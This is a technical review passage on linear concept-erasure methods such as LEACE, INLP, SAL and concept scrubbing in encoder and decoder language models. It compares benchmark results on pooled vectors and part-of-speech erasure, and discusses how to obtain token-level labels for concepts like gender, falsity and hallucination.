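One way around these problems is to use the decoder as if it were an encoder. The researcher runs it on a text, combines its hidden states into one vector (called pooling), erases the concept from that vector and passes the result to a separate classifier. This method needs only one sequence-level label per text, and within this setup the guarantee holds as it does for [CLS], because the classifier receives only the edited vector.

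The two common substitutes for a summary vector are the last token's hidden state and the average of all the tokens' hidden states. Only the last token's state can reflect the whole text, but the experiments with Qwen3.5 suggest that it may leave out a good deal. The average includes the states of early tokens, which can't reflect the text after them. A detail that shows up in only a few states also has little effect on an average of 2,000 states.

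Erasure looks easy when the vector carries little of the concept. In the test with personal data, a method that brought the network's accuracy down from 72% to 50% would have removed everything detectable in the pooled vector, but the tokens that contained the data would be as revealing as before. An edit fitted on averages also carries no guarantee for single tokens. If women's states are higher than men's by *δ* at one position and lower by *δ* at another, the differences cancel and the average is guarded, but a linear probe can still detect gender at either position.

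### LEACE on pooled vectors in LIBERTy

Toker and colleagues averaged the token vectors, as Simai and colleagues did, to test LEACE in their LIBERTy benchmark. They tested it on only one of the benchmark's three datasets, a set of invented medical forum posts averaging about 310 words. The model being explained classifies the writer as having migraine, sinusitis or influenza, and the concepts are symptoms such as headache, fever and sensitivity to light. As with the résumés, the reference effect is the change in the prediction when GPT-4o writes the post again with one symptom changed but the same background and story structure.

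To estimate this effect with LEACE, they erased the symptom from the mean-pooled vector and took the difference between the predictions before and after. They did this for three models fine-tuned on the task: DeBERTa (an encoder), T5 (an encoder-decoder), and Qwen2.5-1.5B (a decoder).

They scored the estimates on error distance and order-faithfulness. Error distance is how far an estimate is from the reference effect, so 0 is perfect. Order-faithfulness is how often a method correctly identifies which of two changes affects a class's probability more, so 1 is perfect and random answers would get about 0.5. The table compares LEACE with two other methods. Matching uses a DeBERTa model, fine-tuned to predict the disease, to find similar posts that differ in the symptom. The other method has Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite the post with the symptom changed.

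| Model explained | LEACE: error / order | Matching: error / order | Rewriting: error / order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (encoder) | 0.62 / 0.42 | 0.18 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.47 |
| T5 (encoder and decoder) | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.31 / 0.78 | 0.54 / 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (decoder) | 0.87 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.73 | 0.59 / 0.46 |

LEACE did much worse than matching on all three models, and its error was largest on the decoder, Qwen. These results don't show that erasure fails on decoders in particular, because the comparison includes only one decoder, which was also the least accurate model at the task, with 63% of diagnoses right compared with 72% for DeBERTa. LEACE also ranked the effects barely better on the encoder than on Qwen.

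LEACE did somewhat better when the task was to rank the symptoms by their overall importance to a model. On Qwen, LEACE put 62% of the pairs in the right order, while the matching method put 86% in the right order.

Toker and colleagues left out the other two datasets, on résumé screening and violence against nurses, because they take LEACE to require that one value of the concept mean its absence. A patient can have no headache, but gender has no such value, so they consider erasing it ill-defined. The theorem in *LEACE* does not require this, and Belrose and colleagues erased gender themselves. The theorem applies to two or more unordered classes. With two classes, swapping the labels turns *δ* into −*δ*, but the edit stays the same because *δ* appears twice in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula.

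A related difficulty is that the benchmark measures the effect of changing a concept from one value to another, such as from female to male, whereas LEACE shows what the classifier predicts when it cannot tell the values apart. LEACE moves both groups to the overall mean instead of moving one group to the other's mean.

The same mismatch affects the symptoms. If half of the patients have a headache, LEACE moves the average patient with a headache only halfway towards those without one. For a classifier that is linear in the pooled vector, the estimated effect on its scores would on average be half the difference between the two groups. The estimate may also include the effects of other symptoms. In this dataset the disease determines the symptoms, so patients who are sensitive to light tend to be dizzy as well, and the difference in means for one symptom contains part of the other. GPT-4o's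 rewrites of the posts, by contrast, changed only the one symptom. Some of LEACE's poor score therefore comes from the comparison with these rewrites. The scores are a reason not to use LEACE to estimate the effect of switching between two values, but they are only weak evidence about whether it removes a concept.

### Equal means and fair decisions

For an employer, it matters more whether decisions based on the edited vector are fair. Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) take up this question in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*. They call a distribution of vectors ideal if the best possible classifier on it is exactly fair, no matter how one weighs its different errors, and they look for the ideal distribution closest to the original. One of their fairness criteria is equal opportunity, under which qualified women and qualified men have the same chance of acceptance.

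They derive exact conditions for this when each vector is a single number with a normal distribution in each group. Women and men must have the same gap, measured in standard deviations, between the averages of qualified and unqualified people, the same ratio of the two standard deviations, and the same ratio of qualified to unqualified people.

These conditions differ from LEACE's. Suppose half of each group is qualified and all standard deviations are 1. Qualified women average 2 and unqualified women 0, while qualified men average 3 and unqualified men −1. Women and men both have an overall mean of 1, so gender is linearly guarded. The most accurate classifier accepts everyone above 1. It accepts 84% of the qualified women and 98% of the qualified men, because the averages for qualified and unqualified men are further apart. Equal means are not necessary for an ideal distribution either.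 Adding 10 to every man's number would make gender obvious but would not change whether the three conditions hold, since the classifiers in this theory know each person's group and can use a separate cutoff for each group.

Sharma and colleagues compare edits on such simple distributions, including one that matches the groups' means, which is LEACE's condition. They also apply affine edits to language models' internal vectors, including for predicting occupations in Bias in Bios, and report that their approach makes such edits more effective without a large loss in accuracy. But their conditions require two labels for each vector, the person's group and the correct decision. Bias in Bios has both, but when a model writes a paragraph about Maria, there is no correct next word to serve as the second label.

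### What pooled tests say about generated text

A decoder does not compute its answer from an average of its hidden states, so LIBERTy's predictions after erasure must come from something that takes such an average as input. Such tests show whether the average contains information about a concept and whether a classifier trained on the average can predict without that information. They give no direct evidence about the text the model would write, because the edit does not change the individual hidden states or their stored keys and values, which the model uses to generate text.

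An employer who only needs a decision could still use this method. The decoder would process each résumé, and a separate classifier trained on the edited averages would select candidates to interview. Fitting the edit would take one gender label per résumé and no token-level labels. But if the employer then asked the same decoder to write Maria a letter explaining the decision, the decoder would use unedited hidden states, and her gender could influence every sentence.

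## Part of speech, a concept that has token-level labels

Measuring how erasure changes the text a decoder generates requires editing the hidden states of individual tokens while the model runs. Belrose and colleagues did this for part of speech, the grammatical class of a word (noun, verb, determiner and so on), using a label for every token. If the erasure formulas failed on decoders in general, they should fail in this experiment too. The experiment was based on earlier work on BERT.

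### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses part of speech when it predicts words. They fitted INLP to the last-layer hidden states of 100,000 tokens, each paired with its word's part-of-speech tag, then passed edited states to BERT's word-prediction layer. In the easier version of the task, where the input includes the word to be predicted, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 61.9% after INLP erased a coarse set of 12 tags.

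Almost any large edit will lower accuracy, so the researchers added two controls. The first removed the same number of directions, 264 out of 768, but chose them at random. Accuracy fell only to 89.7%, so most of the original loss came from the particular directions INLP picked. The second control tested whether those directions held more than part of speech. The researchers attached the correct tag to each edited state, as a learned vector of 32 numbers, and retrained the prediction layer. Accuracy rose to 97.3%, which is higher than before the edit, but retraining with the tags also improved the unedited model by 3 to 4 points.

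The method also identified a concept that a probe could detect but the model apparently didn't use. A probe predicted with 85% accuracy whether a word starts a phrase, compared with 59% for a constant guess. Erasing this information very slightly improved word prediction.

In the harder version, a mask hides the word and BERT has to infer it from the context. Erasing part of speech reduced accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while erasing random directions reduced it only to 54.6%. Function words suffered most, with accuracy falling from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. This makes sense, because knowing that the missing word is a determiner leaves only a handful of candidates, compared with thousands for a noun. In some sentences the edited model replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final".

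### How much of the effect was INLP's own

*LEACE* repeats the easier version with 18 tags, editing one layer at a time and running the later layers as usual. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, nearly half of each vector, but a classifier could still predict the tag better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17, since the differences between 18 class means span at most 17 dimensions. The methods also gave different results for where part of speech matters. INLP did the most harm at layer 6, whereas LEACE changed little before layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11.

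Belrose and colleagues conclude that the effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11. Elazar and colleagues found the same peak with INLP when they tested single layers. But they measured the loss beyond that of a control that removed equally many random directions, while the random baseline in the replication removed only 18. Some of INLP's peak at layer 6 may therefore be harm from deleting any 360 dimensions.

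They also checked whether part of speech stays erased. When they removed it at one of the first seven layers, new probes on the layers above were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than on the unedited model. They edited every token except special markers such as [CLS], so the later layers probably rebuilt most of it from information that a linear probe could not detect. Editing every word at a single layer does not keep a concept out of the layers above.

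*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compared three erasure methods on BERT with the full set of controls. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each method is applied, in the easier version, where the unedited model gets 94.1%. The second figure in each cell is the accuracy after erasing the same number of random directions. A dependency label is a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object.

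| Concept erased | INLP / random | Mean Projection / random | LEACE / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech (12 tags) | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |
| Fine part of speech (45 tags) | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Dependency labels (41) | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |

For fine tags and dependency labels, removing random directions did more harm than removing the ones INLP chose. INLP had applied 765 and 779 projections to vectors of 768 numbers, so too little of each vector remained to tell what caused the harm. In the comparisons for Mean Projection and LEACE, removing random directions did almost no harm, so one can be more confident that the harm from these methods came from removing the concept.

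The choice of method also matters for coarse tags, where INLP did pass the random control. Part of speech appears to contribute 21 points to BERT's accuracy when it is erased with INLP, but only 4 when it is erased with LEACE. With LEACE, the loss was again mainly on function words, with a drop of 68 points for determiners and none for nouns or verbs. These figures come from a single run, and the figures for individual tags are based on few words. The determiner figures are all multiples of 1/34, so the test probably contained only a few dozen determiners.

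### Concept scrubbing

According to Belrose and colleagues, INLP does so much collateral damage that applying it to several layers of a transformer turns the output into gibberish. This problem is separate from the shortage of token-level labels, since Elazar and colleagues had a label for every token and still had to limit INLP to one layer.

LEACE makes much smaller edits, so one can apply it at every layer. Belrose and colleagues call this concept scrubbing. It takes a model, a collection of texts and one tag per token, and works through the model from the bottom:

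1. Convert every token into its starting vector.
2. Fit LEACE to the current vectors and their tags, and store the resulting edit.
3. Apply that edit to the vectors.
4. Run the next layer on the edited vectors to get a new set of vectors.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when there are no more layers.

The result is one stored edit per layer, which one applies whenever the model runs on a new text.

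Each edit changes what the later layers compute, so an edit fitted to the unedited model may not match the vectors it is applied to. It would be simpler to run the unedited model once, fit all the edits to its hidden states and switch them on together, but this would not account for those changes.

Suppose a word's vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs. The second is 0 for nouns and, for verbs, 1 or −1 equally often. Only the first number has different means for nouns and verbs, so LEACE sets it to zero. Now suppose the next layer computes one number by adding half of the first number to the absolute value of the second. In the unedited model, this gives 0.5 + 0 for nouns and −0.5 + 1 for verbs. Both are 0.5, so LEACE fitted to the unedited model would remove nothing at this layer. After the first edit, though, the new number is 0 for nouns and 1 for verbs, so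 a probe can predict the tag perfectly. Concept scrubbing fits the second edit after applying the first, so it removes this difference.

*On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024), which scrubs gender from speech-recognition models, gives the same reason for fitting the layers in order. The main drawback is storage. Belrose and colleagues kept every token's hidden states between layers, which took up to 500 GB. Recomputing the states from the start for each layer avoids this, but the computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

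### The experiment on Pythia and LLaMA

They scrubbed part of speech from four Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and three LLaMA models, with 7 to 30 billion. For each family, they fitted the edits on 2²² tokens (about 4.2 million) of text similar to its training data and tested the models on another 2²² tokens. The part-of-speech labels came from the tagging program spaCy.

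The loss is in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. In English, a byte is usually one character. The last column gives the loss of a baseline that ignores context and predicts each token from its overall frequency.

| Model | No edit | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
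| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

For LLaMA 7B, LEACE raised the loss by 1.04 bits per byte. That is about 6.2 bits for a five-letter word and its space, so the edited model typically assigns the correct word about 1/75 of the probability it had before.

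Part-of-speech erasure is the best evidence that linear erasure can work on decoders. It edits every token's representation at the input to every layer, needs no summary vector, and runs on models with up to 30 billion parameters. Once the tokens have part-of-speech tags, fitting the edits is routine.

The edited models, though, are not usable. After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models do worse than the baseline that ignores the context. Missing information cannot fully explain this, because a model with no information about the context could still predict from token frequencies. Some of the loss must arise because the upper layers receive vectors unlike those in training and process them badly. The results therefore show that the models depend on the erased directions, but not how much knowing the part of speech helps in predicting text.

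The random control supports the first of these conclusions, but it is a weaker test than it looks. For each batch of text, Belrose and colleagues drew a random subspace with as many dimensions as LEACE removes and projected it out at every layer. On average, a random subspace of *k* dimensions contains *k/d* of the variance of *d*-dimensional vectors. If the tags span 17 dimensions, as in the BERT experiment, and the vectors have 4,096, as in LLaMA 7B, the share is 0.4%. The directions that separate nouns from verbs probably contain much more. The control therefore shows that deleting 17 random dimensions does less harm, but it doesn't rule out that an equally large change in other directions would do as much. A stricter control would match the size of the change, as *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) does in tests on BERT.

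### SAL and collateral damage

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) presents SAL (spectral attribute removal). SAL computes a matrix of the covariance of each vector component with each class. A standard decomposition of this matrix gives perpendicular directions, ordered by their covariance with the labels, and SAL projects out the strongest. In the decoder experiment, Belrose and colleagues removed every direction with nonzero covariance, which is enough for linear guardedness. With two classes, removing them all is the same as Mean Projection.

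Like LEACE, this version of SAL makes the class means equal. But it doesn't adjust for correlations between the numbers in a vector, and it doesn't subtract the overall mean before projecting. The second difference can have the larger effect. In the earlier example with covariance matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and *δ* = (1, 0), the mean was zero, and the mean squared change was 2 for an orthogonal projection and 1.5 for LEACE. If the first number instead had a mean of 5, SAL would still set it to zero, so its mean squared change would be 2 + 25 = 27, while LEACE's would remain 1.5.

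Since both methods remove all the linearly readable information about part of speech, Belrose and colleagues attribute SAL's extra loss to collateral damage. On LLaMA 7B, SAL raised the loss by 2.55 bits per byte and LEACE by 1.04, so about 59% of SAL's effect was avoidable. SAL alone would have led researchers to greatly overestimate how much the model relies on part of speech. LEACE could also lead to an overestimate, though a smaller one. It makes the smallest edit in squared distance, but a network may be more sensitive to a small change in one direction than to a large change in another.

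### Which word a tag describes

In the sentence "She managed a team of six", the tag for "managed" is verb. BERT uses the hidden state at that position to predict "managed" itself, so erasing the tag removes information about the word it has to predict. A decoder uses the hidden state of "managed" to predict the next word, "a", which is a determiner.

*LEACE* states that, for BERT, each piece of a word receives the whole word's tag, and it describes no other way of assigning tags for the decoders. Presumably, then, each of the decoders' hidden states was also labeled with the tag of its own token. If *hᵢ* is the edited state of token *i* and *zᵢ* is its tag, the edit ensures that Cov(*hᵢ*, *zᵢ*) = 0, but not that Cov(*hᵢ*, *zᵢ₊₁*) = 0.

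The class of a word and the class of the next word are related, because a determiner usually comes before a noun or an adjective. But suppose one number in the state of "a" is high when the context makes a noun likely next, as in "a team", and low when it makes an adjective likely, as in "a new team". This number can vary among determiners without changing their mean, so the edit can leave it in place. The experiment thus erased the class of the words already in the text, but may have left much of the model's prediction of the next word's class. Erasing that prediction would require no more labelling, since one could use the same tagged text with every tag moved back by one token.

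A part-of-speech tag can also depend on words that come after the token. BERT's hidden states can reflect those words, but a decoder's hidden state depends only on the text so far. For example, "Lead" is a verb in the résumé line "Lead a team of six" but not in "Lead accountant since 2019". If each line starts a text, the decoder's hidden states at "Lead" are identical, so they cannot distinguish the two uses, even though the tags are correct.

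Part of speech may also remain linearly readable from the hidden states because of where Belrose and colleagues made their edits. They edited the input to each transformer block immediately after normalisation, which rescales the vector. In Pythia and LLaMA, a block normalises a copy of the hidden state, computes its result from the copy and adds that result to the original. The edit changes only the copy that the block uses, so the original passes unedited to the next block and eventually to the output.

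The edited copies still contain information about part of speech. At the first layer, each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, and these vectors will normally still differ after the edit, so a lookup table could recover the usual part of speech of most words. Belrose and colleagues therefore claim only that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded information about part of speech.

### Speech, where the labels follow the sound

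*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) applied LEACE to two speech models that combine an audio encoder with a language model, to test whether such models in effect transcribe a recording before they answer questions about it. If they do, erasing the text from their hidden states should ruin their answers.

Each audio hidden state corresponds to a short slice of sound, and a natural token-level label is the character spoken at that moment. Billa trained a probe to predict characters from the hidden states and used its predictions as the labels, so their quality depended on the probe's accuracy on each model. On Qwen2-Audio, the probe recovered about half of the characters at every layer tested up to layer 20, but only 29% at the last. On Ultravox, it recovered 3% at the first layer and 20% at the last.

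Billa then edited nine layers at once, including while the models generated their answers. With the character labels, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy fell to zero on four of five tasks. Ultravox's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 9.0% at classifying news by topic, but only from 86.1% to 63.8% at judging whether a film review was positive. Billa's explanation is that the probe cannot erase information it cannot detect. Labelling every position is of limited use if the model does not represent the concept at the labelled position.

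Erasure using labels based only on the first word of each recording did more damage, reducing both models to at most 0.3% on every task. Removing the same number of random dimensions left Ultravox at 78.9% on news topics and 84.6% on reviews.

But scores near zero are suspicious, because guessing would get about 25% with four topics and about 50% with two kinds of review. A model that had lost only the words of the recording should still be able to name a topic, so these edits probably stopped the models from giving valid answers at all. The edits were also cruder than standard LEACE. Billa had to leave out the step that allows for the mean, because the mean of the audio states did not suit the models' generated text, and including it made the models collapse. Without that step, LEACE has the same weakness as SAL when the mean is far from zero.

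### Tests on narrower concepts

Part of speech is involved in almost every word a model predicts, so a large loss after erasing it is not very informative. Belrose and colleagues asked for experiments on much narrower concepts, to test whether scrubbing changes a model's behaviour in the expected ways.

Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, used a design close to this one, but with a small model. They trained a transformer with three encoder and three decoder layers to translate artificial English sentences into Japanese. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". In the test sentences, they described indirect objects or subjects, as in "The friend in the room broke a cup". A grammar generated all the sentences, so every token had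 exact syntactic labels without manual annotation.

The full model translated 47% of the new sentences with indirect objects correctly. Kumon and Yanaka switched off some of its weights and found a subnetwork that translated 91% correctly. They then erased all syntactic information about where phrases begin and end, which brought the subnetwork's accuracy close to zero. They also erased a narrower concept, labeling only the phrases that contained a modified indirect object. Accuracy fell much less, although a subnetwork that relied on this structure should have failed completely. They conclude that the subnetwork also uses some other method that does not follow the syntax.

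More surprisingly, in the test on subjects, erasing information about modified direct objects made the subnetwork considerably better, especially on a second task, converting sentences into logical formulas. Kumon and Yanaka infer that the subnetwork had relied too heavily on the one position in which it had seen such phrases. Here, different narrow erasures had different, interpretable effects.

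They also checked whether the erasure had removed other information, by testing whether a linear classifier could still translate the individual content words, which requires no syntax. For the full model, erasing all phrase boundaries lowered the share of sentences with every content word right only from 90.1% to 88.8%. Their check that the syntax was gone is less convincing. In almost all cases, a probe could not label every word correctly in even one test sentence, but a probe could fail that test and still get most words right.

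*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* uses LEACE to erase negation, sentiment and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) from BERT. It measures how much each edit reduces the distance between paired inputs that differ in little besides the erased concept. Erasing negation at layer 11 reduced these distances by about 10%, compared with 0.1% for random edits of matched size. For entailment, the largest reduction was about 4%. The edits passed 8 of 11 checks on whether they affected only the intended concept.

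Both studies meet part of the request, but one used a six-layer model with a vocabulary of fewer than 800 content words, and the other used an encoder. Neither erased a narrow concept, such as an applicant's gender, from every layer of a large decoder and then tested what it wrote.

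## Which concepts can be labelled token by token

Whether annotators can label a concept token by token depends on what the concept is a property of. Part of speech suits token-level erasure because every word has one and a program can tag it. Gender on a résumé is harder to label this way because it belongs to the applicant, and most of the words that describe her have no gender of their own.

### Four concepts in one sentence

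Suppose Maria's résumé says she managed a team of six, but an employer has a model summarise it and the summary begins "The applicant Maria managed a team of nine". The table labels each word for four concepts: its part of speech, whether it belongs to a false claim, the applicant's gender, and whether the finished summary will deceive its reader. A question mark means the label depends on which labelling rule is used or on text the model has not yet written.

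| Word | Part of speech | In a false claim | Applicant's gender | Summary will deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | determiner | no | ? | ? |
| applicant | noun | no | ? | ? |
| Maria | proper noun | no | female | ? |
| managed | verb | no | ? | ? |
| a | determiner | ? | ? | ? |
| team | noun | ? | ? | ? |
| of | preposition | ? | ? | ? |
| nine | numeral | yes | ? | ? |

Part of speech is a property of a word, and annotators can settle most disagreements about it with a page of guidelines.

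The falsity of a claim is a property of a span of words. Labelling it takes more work because somebody has to compare the summary with the résumé. Annotators might also disagree about where the span begins, with one marking "nine" and another "a team of nine". A rule such as "mark the fewest words that need to change" would settle this case. It works less well for "Maria managed Mark" if Mark actually managed Maria. Both people exist and one did manage the other, so no single word is wrong.

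The employer knows that Maria is a woman and can easily label her résumé, but gender is a property of the person, so it is unclear whether "the" in that résumé should be labelled female. One rule would be to label only words that are themselves gendered, such as "Maria" and "she", and give all others the value "none". Fitting LEACE to these three values would make the mean hidden states of female, male and ordinary words equal, which would remove part of what distinguishes names and pronouns from other words. It would remove traces of Maria's gender from the hidden state of "team" only if those traces happened to lie along the directions that LEACE erases.

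A second rule starts the label at the first clue. This suits a decoder, because hidden states before the clue cannot depend on it. If the sentence above opened the text, the label would start at "Maria". In the summary it would start earlier, because the model has already processed the résumé and even the hidden state of "The" can encode her gender. A résumé without a name or pronouns may have no clear starting point, only details such as a sport or a college that each make one gender somewhat more likely.

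The simplest rule, the broadcast label, marks every word in a woman's résumé "female". This correctly records whose résumé each word comes from and takes no extra labelling work, though it makes no sense as a description of a word like "the". The rule becomes awkward when a text mentions several people. In "Maria reported to Mark Weber", it labels "Mark" female, while a rule based on the person each word refers to would label it male.

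Whether a statement is deceptive depends on what comes later. If the next sentence of the summary is "Correction: six", the reader is not misled. Annotators can label every word of a finished summary. But when the model has written only "The", the same beginning can lead to an honest or a deceptive summary if the model samples from its predictions. One could have the model finish the summary 100 times from each token and record the share of completions that deceive. That share is well defined once the annotators agree on how to distinguish deception from an honest misreading. However, a 400-token text would require 40,000 completions, and somebody would have to judge each one.

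### Words split into several tokens

The table treats every word as one token, but models often split words. In Llama-2-7b, "northeastern" becomes "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. "Hawaii" becomes two tokens when capitalized and four when not. Annotators can copy a word's label to all of its pieces, as Belrose and colleagues did with part-of-speech tags for BERT, but the hidden states of some pieces may carry more of the word's meaning than others.

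In a decoder, the last token of a split word or multi-word name probably carries most of the information about the whole. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from linear probes, trained on the hidden states of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the token at the same position and its neighbours. At the last token of a split word or of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers. Other tokens showed no such fall. Feucht and colleagues call this erasure, although nobody edits the model. They suggest that the model replaces information about the separate pieces with a representation of the whole word or name. This agrees with earlier work, which found that facts about the Space Needle are concentrated at its last token, "le".

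The probes measured how information about the pieces disappears, so they are only indirect evidence that the word's meaning takes its place. There are also exceptions, since a model may already have identified the Eiffel Tower after "The", "E" and "iff". Feucht and colleagues used the effect to try to list the multi-token units that each model treats as single items. On Wikipedia text, 44.9% of the sequences they recovered from Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names, but only 5% of those from Llama-3-8b were, and the method missed most such words and names in the text. The effect is therefore not a reliable way to decide which tokens should share a label.

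An eraser fitted on all pieces together may leave the concept readable at the last ones, where most of the meaning seems to be, so tests should probe those pieces separately.

### Labels that depend on later words

In a decoder, the hidden state at the first piece of a word cannot reflect the pieces that follow. Whole words can also depend on later text for their meaning. When a text opens with "Jordan", the hidden state cannot yet show whether the word names a country, as in "Jordan exports phosphate", or a person, as in "Jordan managed a team".

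In *Looking Right is Sometimes Right*, Dukić and Šnajder (2024) suspected that this is why decoders do poorly at sequence labelling, which means assigning a label to each word. They used a grammatical parser to count the links between labelled spans and other words in four training sets. The share pointing to the right was 59% for names, 52% for phrases, 41% for words that report events, and 40% for the things restaurant reviewers comment on, such as the food.

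They then fine-tuned two decoders, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, after letting some groups of layers attend to later words. With the right choice of layers, the models labelled words better than when no layers could do this, and often better than when all layers could. The best choice depended on the task. Small decoders trained from scratch did not benefit. Dukić (2025), in *Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks*, develops the method further and also notes that labels for text from specialised fields often do not exist because labelling it is expensive.

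An employer could not use this remedy inside the screener, because it would change the hidden states the edit is meant for. But a separate encoder that processes the whole sentence could label "Jordan" correctly, and the employer could pair that label with the decoder's unchanged hidden state.

LEACE's guarantee still holds with such labels. At "Jordan", the hidden state can contain at most a prediction of whether the word will turn out to mean a person or a country. LEACE makes the mean hidden states for persons and countries equal, which removes any part of that prediction a linear probe could use.

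At the next word, "managed", the decoder has enough information to conclude that Jordan is a person, and the hidden state may encode this. But "managed" itself is labelled neither person nor country, and an edit fitted to each token's own label does not target information about earlier words in its hidden state. To remove that information as well, the employer would need a second label for each token, such as the type of the most recently mentioned name.

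### Taggers

The easiest way to label tokens is with a tagger, a program trained on hand-labelled text to assign a label to every word. In standard tests, good taggers assign the correct part of speech to about 97% of English words. If the errors were independent, almost half of 20-word sentences would contain at least one. Taggers typically make errors on words with several possible classes, such as "lead", and on text unlike their training data.

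Researchers have used such labels for erasure, most prominently in the part-of-speech experiments with LEACE. Billa's speech experiments did something similar, using a probe to label slices of sound by character. But a tagger must be trained on hand-labelled text, so it cannot supply labels for a concept that nobody has labelled yet.

### Language models as annotators

A language model can apply written instructions to a new concept without such training. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* to label hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Several models wrote long answers about law, medicine, history and other subjects. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model with web search, then picked out names, dates, quantities and citations, searched for evidence, and judged whether each was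 supported. Every token inside an unsupported item received the label "hallucinated". A program discarded any item it could not match to the original wording, because Claude sometimes quoted text that was not in the answer.

They restricted the labels mainly to such items because a full claim often has no clear place in the text. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (December 2025) gives the same reason, noting that an assertion often can't be extracted until the sentence is complete, which breaks the match between labels and tokens.

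On a sample of 50 items, a human annotator agreed with the labels in 84% of cases. This check could not reveal hallucinations that the model had failed to pick out, so Obeso and colleagues also inserted 904 errors into passages based on Wikipedia. The procedure caught 729 of them, or 80.6%. It correctly judged every item it picked out that contained an inserted error, so it missed the rest because it never picked them out. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. Natural hallucinations may be harder to catch than inserted ones, because facts from Wikipedia are easy to look up.

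Even a correct judgement may cover too many tokens. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last token, "02", is wrong, but the others get the same label. The median item was five tokens long, and one in ten had 13 or more. Longer items often came from claims that falsely link real things. "Elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" may be false even though the academy exists, so the annotating model marked the whole phrase.

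Obeso and colleagues dealt with this when they trained probes on the labels. Early in training, the probe had to classify every token. Later, it only had to give a high score to at least one token in each hallucinated item and low scores to all tokens in each supported one. LEACE has no comparable step, so it would count "born" and "in" as examples of hallucination just as much as "02".

The labels were still good enough to train useful detectors. On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe gave a hallucinated item a higher score than a supported one 87% of the time, compared with 71% for measures of the model's uncertainty. At a threshold that falsely flagged 10% of the supported items, the probe caught 65% of the hallucinated ones.

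These labels also describe the text itself, so researchers can reuse them with another model. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did almost as well when trained on text from Llama-3.1-8B as on text from Mistral itself. The same labelled text could supply the pairs for an eraser on either model.

Obeso and colleagues used their probes to detect hallucinations and to stop a model from answering when the probe's score was too high. They did not fit an eraser. Erasing the signal that the probes detect could test whether a model relies on it when it responds "I don't know". Erasure would not make the model more truthful, since it would remove a sign that something is wrong.

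### Labels from sparse autoencoders

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, wanted labels for much more text. They aimed to train models that have little knowledge of medicine but still have knowledge of related subjects such as biology, so they had to find the medical tokens in the training data.

They used a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, which breaks the model's hidden states into about 16,000 features. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and another classified the features as medical or not from those descriptions. After they discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 remained. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features were four or more standard deviations above their averages. Requiring two features reduced false alarms from broad features that also respond to biochemistry.

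This would find "catheter" but might miss the rest of "insert the catheter". They therefore added any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active, and repeated this until the labels stopped changing. Under this rule, even "the" can be labelled medical if it is in a medical phrase. They chose the thresholds mostly by looking at the results.

Running Gemma on all the training data would have taken too much compute, so they used it to label a sample and trained a classifier that needs less compute on those labels. The classifier is a linear probe on a pair of small language models, one processing text left to right and the other right to left. It needs both directions because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security, and the word that shows which is meant may come after it.

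The final classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages and 0.856 on a mixture of mostly academic papers. F1 combines the share of flagged tokens that are correct with the share of medical tokens found, and 1 is perfect. Rathi and Radford compared the classifier with the autoencoder's labels, which they describe as noisy in systematic ways, so the scores measure how well the classifier reproduces those labels.

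The effect of filtering with the labels is better evidence. Rathi and Radford trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters after removing the flagged tokens, and it did no better on medical text than a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole medical documents instead was equivalent to reducing the computation to about 1/30.

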